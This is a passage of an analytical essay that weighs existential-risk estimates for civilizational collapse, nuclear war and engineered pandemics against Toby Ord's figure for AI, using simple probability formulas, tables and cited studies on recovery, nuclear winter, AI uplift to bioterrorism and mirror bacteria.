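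Regrowing the population looks like less of a problem than rebuilding industry. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that a population could recover from a 90% loss in about 100 years at the record growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 at the slower pace of farming societies. Even 240 years may be optimistic. Europe took two centuries to recover from the Black Death, which killed at most half its people, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take more than 650 years. Even that is much shorter than most of Rodriguez's estimates for rebuilding industry.

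A more basic objection is that the population might not grow at all. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum post, attributes this argument to two chapters of the anthology *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), one by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and the other by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. Rapid growth has been normal only for the last few hundred years, and if couples have fewer than two children on average, a population shrinks whatever its size. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on population size, so a small population might never regain the technology it had lost. This is a reason to raise *n*, but it is unclear by how much, because birth rates have fallen as people moved to cities, stayed in school longer and gained access to contraception, and a collapse would reverse much of that.

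### What if people rebuild something worse?

So far, any rebuilt civilization has counted as a recovery, but people could also rebuild one that ends in what Ord calls unrecoverable dystopia.

Rodriguez considered whether survivors might turn against technology for causing their disaster. She thinks this is unlikely to last, because every group would have to keep rejecting technology for thousands of years despite its obvious benefits.

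Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), summarized his view in a comment on the video from A Happier World. He thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He is more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for humanity's future than today's. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* makes the related criticism that researchers have written a lot about whether civilization would recover but almost nothing about whether it would then flourish.

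The formula can include this risk as *v*, the chance that the disaster leads to a rebuilt civilization that has permanently lost its potential. *n* then becomes *n* + (1 − *n*) × *v*. If *v* is 5% in the original example, *q* rises from 2.5% to about 3.9%. But *v* should include only the extra risk that comes from the collapse. A rebuilt civilization might well face dangerous AI and engineered pathogens, but so will ours if it never collapses.

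### How far apart opinions are

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put humanity's chance of recovering from a collapse at 99.9%, while others put it at 10%. He considers recovery very uncertain and says he is not an expert on it, so his book takes no position on how likely a permanent collapse is.

If *e* is 1% and *c* is 30%, the optimists' *n* of 0.1% makes *q* about 1%, while the pessimists' *n* of 90% makes it 28%. The evidence fits the optimists better if the survivors can still farm, because people have built civilizations from farming villages many times. The evidence for recovery is weaker when it comes to rebuilding industry, and weakest for a world so hot that farming is difficult. To get *q* to 50%, even someone who puts *n* at 90% would have to believe that the disaster has at least a 55% chance of bringing down civilization everywhere.

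## Nuclear war: why a higher non-recovery probability is not enough

Even if the survivors of a nuclear war were certain never to recover, Ord's figures would put the existential risk from nuclear war at 5%, half his 10% for AI. His actual estimate for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected a higher figure before he researched the book. The estimate combines a 5% chance of full-scale war with a non-recovery probability, *q*, of 2%. To match the risk from AI, *q* would have to be 10% ÷ 5%, or 200%.

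A more likely war isn't enough either. If a full-scale war were certain to happen but *q* stayed at 2%, the risk would be only 2%. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate for AI therefore has to raise both numbers:

| *q* | Chance of full-scale war this century that brings the risk to 10% | Compared with Ord's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Ord) | 500% (impossible) | – |
| 10% | 100% | 20 times |
| 20% | 50% | 10 times |
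| 50% | 20% | 4 times |
| 100% | 10% | 2 times |

These thresholds fall if AI is less dangerous than Ord thinks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a critic who put the AI risk at 2% would not really be far from his own view, because it takes little evidence to shift such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five. If the AI risk is 2%, the break-even *q* for nuclear war is 40%, which is at least possible but is twenty times Ord's own figure.

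### How likely is a full-scale war?

Ord's 5% a century is about 0.05% a year, and other estimates are often much higher. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. If that chance stayed constant, the probability of a century without such a war would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability of a war would then be 63%, and the break-even *q* would fall from an impossible 200% to about 16%.

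| Constant yearly chance of full-scale war | Chance within a century | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (close to Ord) | 5% | 200% (impossible) |
| 0.1% | 10% | 105% (impossible) |
| 0.2% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 25% |
| 1% | 63% | 16% |
| 2% | 87% | 12% |

History does little to show which row is right. The chance of avoiding a full-scale nuclear war from 1945 to 2026 was 44% at a rate of 1% a year and 96% at Ord's rate. Avoiding one was thus about twice as likely on Ord's figure, which is weak evidence in his favour. The evidence against a rate of 3% a year is stronger, since the chance would have been only 8%.

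Expert opinion doesn't settle it either. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) collects estimates made over several decades. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and the most common band, 1–9%, had only 18. People who had lived through the same crisis disagreed almost as much. President Kennedy thought the chance that the Soviets would go to war over Cuba in 1962 had been between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than 1 in 100.

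Most of these numbers also cover events smaller than a full-scale war. A single terrorist bomb would count as an attack in the Lugar survey. Martin Hellman, whose estimate Scouras also lists, put the chance that a future crisis like the Cuban one leads to the use of nuclear weapons at 0.1–0.2% a year, or 10–18% over a century. Some of those crises might end after one or two explosions, so his figure shouldn't be combined with the *q* for an all-out war.

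Scouras considers all the estimates questionable because they differ widely and rest on intuition or very simple analysis. A reader could reasonably put the chance of war at several times Ord's estimate, perhaps ten times. With a 50% chance of war, *q* would still have to be 20%.

### The study that comes closest to reversing the order

Denkenberger and colleagues come closer than anyone else to putting numbers on both factors that would place nuclear war above AI. They wanted to know whether a donor would do more for the long-term future by paying for research on AI safety or on resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They built two versions of their model. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for the survey version, partly from a poll of researchers on global catastrophes,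 and Anders Sandberg chose those for the expert version. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war between the US and Russia | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Share of humanity's future potential lost if it happens | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Mean share lost | 42% | 7% |

The two versions reach similar war probabilities in different ways. Denkenberger started from an older analysis of how false alarms in the US warning system could lead to a launch, and lowered its estimate because no such war had happened in 47 years. He left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so his figure is probably too low for all full-scale nuclear war. Sandberg based his estimate on the fact that no nuclear war has happened since 1945. If the yearly chance of war is constant but unknown, with the spread each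 of them assumed for 2022, both versions imply about a 40% chance of war within a century, eight times Ord's figure.

They differ far more on the damage, and here the choice of average matters. Most inputs in the model follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Its median is the square root of the two ends of the range multiplied together, so a range of 1–90% has a median of √(1% × 90%), or about 9.5%. The mean is about 24%, because the few very large losses in the tail raise it. The mean is the right figure to use because existential risk is an average over all possible outcomes, including the worst.

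Even a certain war would not quite match the 10% for AI if the loss were 9.5%, but a 41% chance of war would be enough if the loss were 24%. The 24% mean is somewhat too high because about 4% of the curve lies above a loss of 100%, which is impossible. Counting those cases as losses of 100% lowers the mean to about 20% and raises the necessary chance of war to about 51%.

Denkenberger and colleagues put the survey answers, whose mean was 42%, directly into the model instead of fitting a curve to them. With that mean, a 24% chance of war would be enough to match Ord's figure for AI. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of war gives a loss of about 17%, well above Ord's figure, whereas Sandberg's mean of 7% gives about 3%, well below it.

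Their own figure for AI is about 5.4%, which is lower than Ord's. It is a weighted average of two estimates. The first multiplies a total existential risk of 16% over the next hundred years by AI's estimated 26% share, which gives about 4%. The second is a direct estimate of 8% and gets half the weight of the first. With the 5.4% figure, nuclear war is about three times as great a risk as AI in the survey version and about half as great in Sandberg's. Almost all of the difference between the paper's two results comes from different estimates of how much of the future a war would destroy.

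There are good reasons to distrust the 42%. ALLFED, the organization behind the survey, researches resilient foods. It sent the questions to 32 people, and eight replied. Four of those eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues themselves expect ALLFED's members to overestimate the damage from a nuclear war.

The answers to another question make the 42% look even less reliable. Respondents also estimated how much of humanity's potential would be lost if world food production suddenly fell by 10%, for example because of an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. Their mean answer was 13%, while Sandberg's was 0.03%. It is hard to believe that the original eruption destroyed an eighth of humanity's potential. The respondents may have thought that a food shortage today could start a nuclear war, a danger the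 paper mentions, but that would be a reason to worry about the war rather than the shortage.

The non-recovery probability, *q*, could be much lower than even a reliable figure for the mean loss of potential. The survey covered every way a war might make the long-term future worse, including survivors with worse values and AI systems that people later build with those values. A war certain to make the future a quarter less valuable would therefore count as a 25% loss, as would a war with a 25% chance of ending civilization for good, but Ord's definition includes only the second.

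Denkenberger and colleagues write that AI is a more important problem than nuclear war. They still found, with at least 84% confidence, that money for resilient foods would do more good than extra money for AI safety, even if donors had already spent nearly $100 million on the foods. This was largely because so few people were working on the foods. Denkenberger and colleagues expected AI safety to receive $3 billion, whereas donors had so far spent less than $1 million on resilient foods.

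### Why researchers expect people to survive

Most of the danger to people outside the countries at war comes from nuclear winter. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the heat of a large enough fire in a burning city could carry soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain and it can stay for years. The soot would block sunlight and quickly cool the land, and harvests would fail even in countries that were not bombed.

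Each step in this chain is uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, found that the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. How modern cities would burn and how people would respond to the shortages are among the least understood steps. The committee laid out four possible wars for other scientists to model, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and did not consider fallout. It noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries now have, and that some had assumed countries would fire everything, whereas the committee thought about half was more likely. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided.

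Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the bombs' survivors would starve if smoke blocked the sun for five years and the world had only its usual half-year of stored food. Newer famine models differ mainly in their assumptions about how people would react. If trade stops and farmers adapt little, hunger could kill more people than the bombs. If countries keep trading, move their crops to warmer regions and quickly produce resilient foods, they could prevent most of those deaths, perhaps all.

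A famine that killed 90% of people would still leave hundreds of millions alive, and Rodriguez thought extinction very unlikely in a similar case. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was most persuaded by the opinion of the scientists who study nuclear winter. When asked, they say they don't see how it could cause extinction, even though they might be expected to hold the most extreme views about it. Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory in the 1980s, did think nuclear winter could cause extinction.

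Ord's main example of a refuge is New Zealand. It is not an important target, the sea around it would moderate the cooling, and its people could fish. They might be unable to import new microprocessors, but Ord saw no clear reason why their industrial society would collapse. The same goes for south-east Australia. If he is right, the war would not destroy civilization everywhere, so it would not matter whether anyone could rebuild it from nothing.

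A refuge could still fail if desperate people from elsewhere overwhelmed it, or if it ran out of fuel and spare parts that it couldn't make. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how everyone might die: hunter-gatherers would starve because they store little food, while people in rich countries would live on stored food for a time but might not learn to hunt and gather before it ran out. For humanity to die out, though, every refuge would have to fail.

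Scouras is more confident than Ord, writing that there is "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". He supports this with a history of earlier fears. In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, until scientists learned that its effects were limited in area and time. The main worry was damage to the ozone layer in the 1970s and nuclear winter in the 1980s.

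However, when Scouras says that nuclear war is not an existential risk, he means that it would not cause extinction. He accepts that it could kill billions of people and set civilization back by centuries, but he does not examine whether such a setback could become permanent. His certainty that nuclear war would not cause extinction is also hard to reconcile with his view that scientists know too little about the effects of nuclear weapons to estimate more than the minimum harm a war would do.

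One can argue that the risk is far below even Ord's estimate. Suppose there is a 1.3% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4% chance that the war then leaves the world unable to produce enough food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage ends in extinction. The risk of extinction is then about 1 in 2 billion a year, or 1 in 18 million a century.

The third number affects the estimate most and is the hardest to defend. It is based on how long a typical mammal species lasts, about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year, but a year of worldwide famine is not ordinary. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that this reasoning was wrong and that the true risk was 1 in 10,000 a century should raise the estimate at least eighteenfold.

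The calculation also covers only extinction soon after the war. It leaves out the chance that survivors fail to rebuild, which may account for more of *q*. In the earlier example, where *e* was 1%, *c* was 30% and *n* was 5%, reducing *e* to zero would lower *q* only from 2.5% to 1.5%.

So for nuclear war to match AI, *q* has to come mostly from a collapse that reaches every refuge and that people never reverse. Suppose the war is certain to cause such a collapse, and the chance of never recovering without coal is 10%, MacAskill's more pessimistic figure. With *e* at 1%, *q* is about 11%, and the war would have to be 92% likely this century to match AI.

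The climate is the best physical reason for choosing a higher *n*. The National Academies mention that a war might trigger long-lasting ice-age conditions, because snow and ice would reflect more sunlight and keep the planet cold after the soot had gone. Survivors would then lack the warm, stable climate in which people first began to farm. Denkenberger and colleagues think a cold period of about a thousand years is unlikely, but find cooling of around 10°C for several years plausible.

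### Larger arsenals and unknown effects

Ord worries mostly about wars that today's science doesn't describe. One worry is that countries may build many more weapons. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a country that expected to lose 99% of its missiles in a surprise attack might want a hundred times as many. He doubts that fallout from even the Cold War arsenals could have caused extinction, but fallout from far larger arsenals might become a serious danger again.

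*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) reports that the treaty's expiry in February 2026 left the United States and Russia, which have the two biggest arsenals, without a shared limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. Russia had proposed keeping the old limits, but the United States wanted a better deal that included China. There was talk of an informal agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the two sides were not negotiating, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

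On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes that each country pledge to keep no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers deployed, the limit in the old treaty. This would not cap warheads, since one missile can carry several. All three countries are still below the limit, so the treaty's end has not yet led to a large build-up of launchers. But Lewis sees no clear end to China's expansion, and he expects it to push first the United States and then Russia to build more.

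This supports Ord's prediction in 2024 that arsenals would grow, but they would have to grow much more to change the ranking. The world had about 12,700 warheads in 2022, so even doubling them would leave far fewer than the roughly 70,000 at the Cold War peak. Each extra warhead may also add less to a nuclear winter. Countries would aim the first ones at the places that matter most to them, and Denkenberger and colleagues expect later ones to fall on areas with fewer people and less to burn. The National Academies add that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

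An arms race on the scale that Ord imagines would be different, and governments could afford one. In the 1950s the United States spent about a tenth of its economic output on its armed forces, roughly three times its share in recent years, and its economy is now much larger. A century is long enough for such a build-up, but the existential risk would rise only by the chance of the build-up multiplied by the chance of a war with those weapons.

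Ord's other worry is that a war might have effects nobody has thought of. Countries had possessed nuclear weapons for 38 years before scientists proposed nuclear winter. Scouras gives the example of a bomb the United States exploded high above the Pacific in 1962. Its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics, was unexpectedly strong. The test also gradually destroyed every commercial satellite in low orbit, which nobody had predicted. A treaty banned such tests the next year, so scientists have had to study these effects mainly with models. They are still finding new ones, and did not examine until 2026 how deeper frost after a war could disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

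These surprises are a good reason not to set *q* close to zero. But scientists have closely studied several supposed routes to extinction and found them much less deadly than feared, so the record doesn't suggest that the next discovery is likely to be an effect that would kill everyone.

A rough calculation shows how likely unknown effects would have to be for nuclear war to match AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a full-scale war has some undiscovered effect that makes permanent failure 50% likely, and that Ord's 2% is right otherwise. Then *q* is about 7%. With a 5% chance of war, the existential risk is 0.34%, more than three times Ord's estimate but still about a thirtieth of AI's. If the chance of war is 1% a year, the risk is about 4%, which is higher than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. Even at that rate of war, the undiscovered effect would need a probability of about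 29% for the risk to match AI's.

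## Engineered pandemics: why a factor of three decides the ranking

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, a third of his figure for AI. In the caption to his table, he says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Pandemics would therefore tie with AI if the pandemic figure were three times too low, making both risks 1 in 10, or if the AI figure were three times too high, making both 1 in 30. Even if Ord's nuclear figure were three times too low and his AI figure three times too high, AI would still be eleven times as great a risk as nuclear war.

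Errors in both figures could put pandemics clearly first. If the pandemic risk is 10% and the AI risk is 3.3%, pandemics are three times as dangerous. Errors could also widen AI's lead. If the pandemic risk is 1.1% and the AI risk is 10%, AI is nine times as dangerous, and if the AI risk is instead 30%, it is 27 times as dangerous. How likely these outcomes are depends partly on whether Ord's errors tend to go in the same direction.

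A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggested that the factor of three reflects rounding. Rounding an estimate to the nearest power of ten can put it off by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, 1 in 30 is almost halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. So even if Ord has the order of magnitude right, the pandemic risk could be as high as AI's or only about a tenth of it.

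### What the 1 in 30 could consist of

Ord split his nuclear figure into a 5% chance of war and a 2% chance of never recovering. He does not appear to have published a split for engineered pandemics, but it is easy to work out what different splits would imply. The probabilities in the second column below are assumptions, and the events are only examples of what each might describe:

| What counts as the event | *p* this century | *q* implied by 1 in 30 | Break-even *q* |
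|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pandemic kills tens of millions of people, as Covid did | 50% | 7% | 20% |
| It kills more than a tenth of humanity, roughly the Black Death's share | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| It kills most people | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| It kills all but a few scattered groups | 5% | 67% | 200% (impossible) |

By the ceiling test, greater pessimism about recovery can reverse the ranking only for an event with a *p* above 10%.

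The 20% row is probably the fairest test. Raising *q* from 17% to 50% multiplies the odds by five, a large but not absurd change. Half of all engineered pandemics worse than the Black Death would then end humanity's future. The evidence on recovery makes that hard to believe of a disease that kills a tenth or even half of humanity, since billions of survivors would still have working farms and power stations. A *q* of 50% would also require that pandemics worse than the Black Death often go on to kill nearly everyone.

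The top row requires the smallest change in the odds, a factor of 3.5, but it has the same difficulty. Covid did not come close to ending civilization, so for one in five engineered pandemics of at least that size to do so, a large share of them would have to be far worse.

### Why Ord expects engineered pandemics to be worse

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, which is 1 in 10,000. He thinks the natural risk can't be much higher than that because humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. Modern travel may have made people more vulnerable, but people now also understand germs, have antibiotics and know how to quarantine the sick. Humans have no comparable record of surviving engineered pathogens.

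Most of the difference between the two figures must come from *q*. Severe natural pandemics happen about once a century, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 implies that almost none of them would be existential catastrophes. Even if an engineered pandemic were certain to happen this century, it would need a 1 in 30 chance of being an existential catastrophe to produce Ord's figure.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he expects this mainly because a person who designs a weapon can aim for deaths directly, whereas natural selection favours deadliness only when it helps a germ spread. He attributes little of the risk to scientists who make pathogens more dangerous for research, because an escaped strain would still be fairly similar to the natural one. Military programmes alarm him more, though an army usually wants its own side to survive. He guesses that over the century more of the risk will come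 from small groups, such as cults, that want to kill everyone.

Such groups now have far fewer resources than an army. But Ord expects biotechnology to become available to many more people, and he says students were using the gene-editing tool CRISPR about a year after it was a breakthrough for leading scientists. Suppose one person in a million would kill everyone if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skills, there is about a 1% chance that any of them is such a person. If 100 million do, there are probably about a hundred such people among them.

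This calculation assumes that people with the skills are as likely as anyone else to want to kill everyone, which may be too pessimistic. Biosecurity professionals whom Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* also said that bioweapons are hard to make, and gave nine reasons why they are rare. So access to the technology may widen more slowly in practice than in theory.

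International law offers little protection. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept making them for years after signing it. The convention had four staff in 2020, and Ord compares its budget to that of an average McDonald's restaurant. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) puts the cost of its support unit at under $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of $77 million and more than 450 posts.

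Millett and Snyder-Beattie also explain why a disease is unlikely to kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, infect people with rare genetic resistance, and overcome doctors' efforts to detect and cure it. In nature, there is often a trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. Each of the worst traits exists in some disease, but no known disease has them all.

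An attacker's intent could weaken all of these protections. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards would prevent 20% of deaths from ordinary biological attacks but reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would plan for medical defences. Intent also weakens the argument that some isolated groups would probably escape, because an attacker who wanted no survivors would try to reach the islands that a natural disease might miss by chance.

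### Evidence that cannot be published

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had left out "quite a lot" about the worst possibilities, because publishing a list would help the people he fears. He accepts that this makes the debate difficult. When someone argues that no pathogen could kill everyone, the best reply might be one that nobody should give in public. But he also says people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have seen something frightening.

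Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A biologist who could show that a feared scenario wouldn't work may never hear about it, and several worried people may be relying on the same untested idea.

A reader can still allow for the secret evidence. Suppose the public evidence supports a risk of 0.1%, and there is a 30% chance that the secret details would justify 10%. The best estimate is then (70% × 0.1%) + (30% × 10%), or about 3.1%, which is close to Ord's figure. It would reach 10% only if the reader were certain that the secret details justified it. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to keep Ord's figure than to triple it.

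### The case for a much lower figure

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) concluded that the arguments in Ord's book do not support its estimate of 1 in 30. For example, Ord describes how often pathogens escape from laboratories, but Thorstad points out that this shows only that escapes happen. A thousand-page study of the most controversial research, prepared for the US government, did not mention existential risk, and the highest death toll it modelled was 80 million.

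Thorstad also thinks Ord makes the Soviet programme sound more successful than it was. Ord reports that it employed 9,000 scientists and stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that the Soviets never made a biological weapon that would change the outcome of even a battle.

Ord and Thorstad also disagree about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, says the cult wanted to destroy humanity, but Thorstad says this is false. Even if Ord is right, the cult tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon, so its case is better evidence that such a motive exists than that anyone can act on it.

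These are good reasons not to treat 1 in 30 as established, but they don't show how much lower the figure should be. Today's failures are also weak evidence about the end of the century. A commenter on Thorstad's post noted that amateur biology might be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie do give lower numbers. Their highest comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. That is well within a factor of three of Ord's figure. They also built models from historical data and earlier risk assessments:

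| Source of the danger | Expected events per century | Chance that each causes extinction | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics caused by research on dangerous pathogens | 0.016–0.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Terrorist attacks that kill more than 5 billion people | 0.0014 | 1 in 10 | 0.014% |
| Biological wars that kill more than 5 billion people | 0.0005 | 1 in 10 | 0.005% |

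The first row starts with a study that put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from US research at 0.002–0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They call the 1 in 10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary, and it also allows for a permanent collapse. The other two rows use a power law, a pattern found in past attacks and wars. For chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended that pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, even though almost all recorded biological attacks killed few people or none.

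The chance of extinction is a thousand times higher in the last two rows than in the first because those rows start from a much larger disaster. Multiplying the first row's 0.8 by the 1 in 10 in the other two would give 8%, nearly as high as AI's risk, but that would be wrong because not every research pandemic would kill more than 5 billion people.

The historical models put the risk hundreds or thousands of times below Ord's estimate, but they omit what worries him most, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say this is the main source of future risk. The first row covers research that Ord also considers a minor part of the danger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that even their wide ranges could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks the models provide little support even for the low figures.

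James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020) reaches a similarly low figure by multiplying the chances of five steps:

- A pathogen that could cause extinction is possible at all: 1%.
- People become able to make it within a century: 10%.
- Someone makes and releases it: 20%.
- Public health measures fail in every major country: 10%.
- Medical researchers fail to find a defence in time: 10%.

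The product is 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. Fodor gives the first step a low probability because few people would have to survive for humanity to continue. If about 7,000 are enough, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the population, while the deadliest strain of Ebola kills about 90% of those it infects. Fodor also doubts that a group could test such a weapon without being noticed. As biotechnology spreads, he expects far more people to use it to cure diseases than to cause them.

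Fodor says that his numbers should not be taken very seriously, and the result changes a lot if the steps are linked. A pathogen that defeated public health measures might well defeat medicine too. If the last two steps always succeeded or failed together, the risk would be ten times higher. Also raising the probability of the first step from 1% to 10% would make the risk a hundred times higher, or 1 in 5,000, which is still far below 1 in 30. His calculation also leaves out a collapse that people survive but never reverse.

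By the same method, Fodor puts AI's risk at 1 in 2,000. AI's lead over engineered pandemics would then grow from threefold to 250-fold, even though Fodor thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also considered biological risks less likely than AI to cause extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

If a reader finds both Ord and the sceptics plausible, their best estimate is a weighted average of the two figures, which should still be fairly close to Ord's. Equal weights on Ord's 3.3% and the sceptics' 0.014% give about 1.7%, which makes AI, at 10%, six times as dangerous as pandemics. Even a 10% weight on Ord's figure gives 0.35%, far above the sceptical estimate. With AI at 10%, a reader can put pandemics hundreds of times lower only if they are almost sure that Ord is wrong.

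### How much artificial intelligence might add

Researchers have recently tried to measure whether language models make biological attacks more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters of the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

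If these yearly rates lasted a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from 26% to 78%. That happens to be a threefold increase, so if *q* stayed the same, Ord's 1 in 30 would become 1 in 10 and pandemics would tie with AI. (Whether an attack carried out with AI's help should count as a pandemic risk or an AI risk is a separate question.)

But *q* would probably not stay the same. Many of the extra epidemics would be caused by people who needed help to do it, and they are less likely than a skilled team to produce the worst kind of pathogen. Ord's figure also already allows for wider access to biotechnology. Most importantly, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than anything that could end civilization. If the chance of such an epidemic is 26%, Ord's figure implies that about one in eight of these epidemics would be an existential catastrophe.

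*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also deals mostly with smaller disasters. In its model, AI could raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add an average of 12,000 deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or fewer than one in 5,000 people worldwide.

A good test score also doesn't prove that AI helps beginners in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. Among those who could use language models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who could use only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, but forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success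 rate.

After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so its results are weak evidence of how useful AI is to a novice now.

The forecasters also disagreed much more than the medians show. Before the results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold range. Asking experts for a better *p* would therefore probably not settle a threefold difference between pandemics and AI.

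Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists used AI to produce new viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its model Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases show that some people are trying to make such weapons, but not that any of them could start a pandemic, let alone one that ended civilization.

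Safeguards could undo much of the increase. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. Their estimate was 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A yearly risk of 0.4% amounts to a 33% chance over a century. With the same *q* as before, the existential risk would be about 4.2%, still less than half of AI's.

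### Mirror bacteria

The strongest new reason to raise the pandemic figure may be a danger that Ord's book did not consider. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same forms. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite ones. The scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, and that the organisms that normally eat bacteria might not eat them.

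This would undermine some of the best reasons for expecting recovery. An ordinary pandemic leaves fields and livestock unharmed, and a remote group can avoid infection by keeping strangers away. Mirror bacteria might infect crops as well as people, and could spread through the environment without human carriers. If the scientists are right, *q* could be much higher than for a disease that infects only humans.

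The chance that mirror bacteria will be released is harder to judge. Nobody is known to have made them, and researchers who accept the warning have a strong reason not to try. The forum post *moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* also stresses that the warning is narrow. The warning does not cover mirror viruses, for example, which are very unlikely to be a threat because they could not use the cells of ordinary living things.

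For engineered pandemics to match AI as an existential risk, mirror bacteria would have to add 6.7 percentage points to Ord's 3.3%. A 13% chance of release this century would be about enough if humanity had a 50% chance of never recovering from a release. With the same chance of never recovering, a 1% chance of release would add only half a percentage point.

Ord may already have counted some of this risk under another heading. He gave unforeseen human-made dangers a separate 1 in 30, and mirror bacteria might be one of them. Moving part of that figure to engineered pandemics would bring their risk closer to AI's without changing the total. Moving all of it would put pandemics at 1 in 15, still below AI.

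### Defences that work against unknown pathogens

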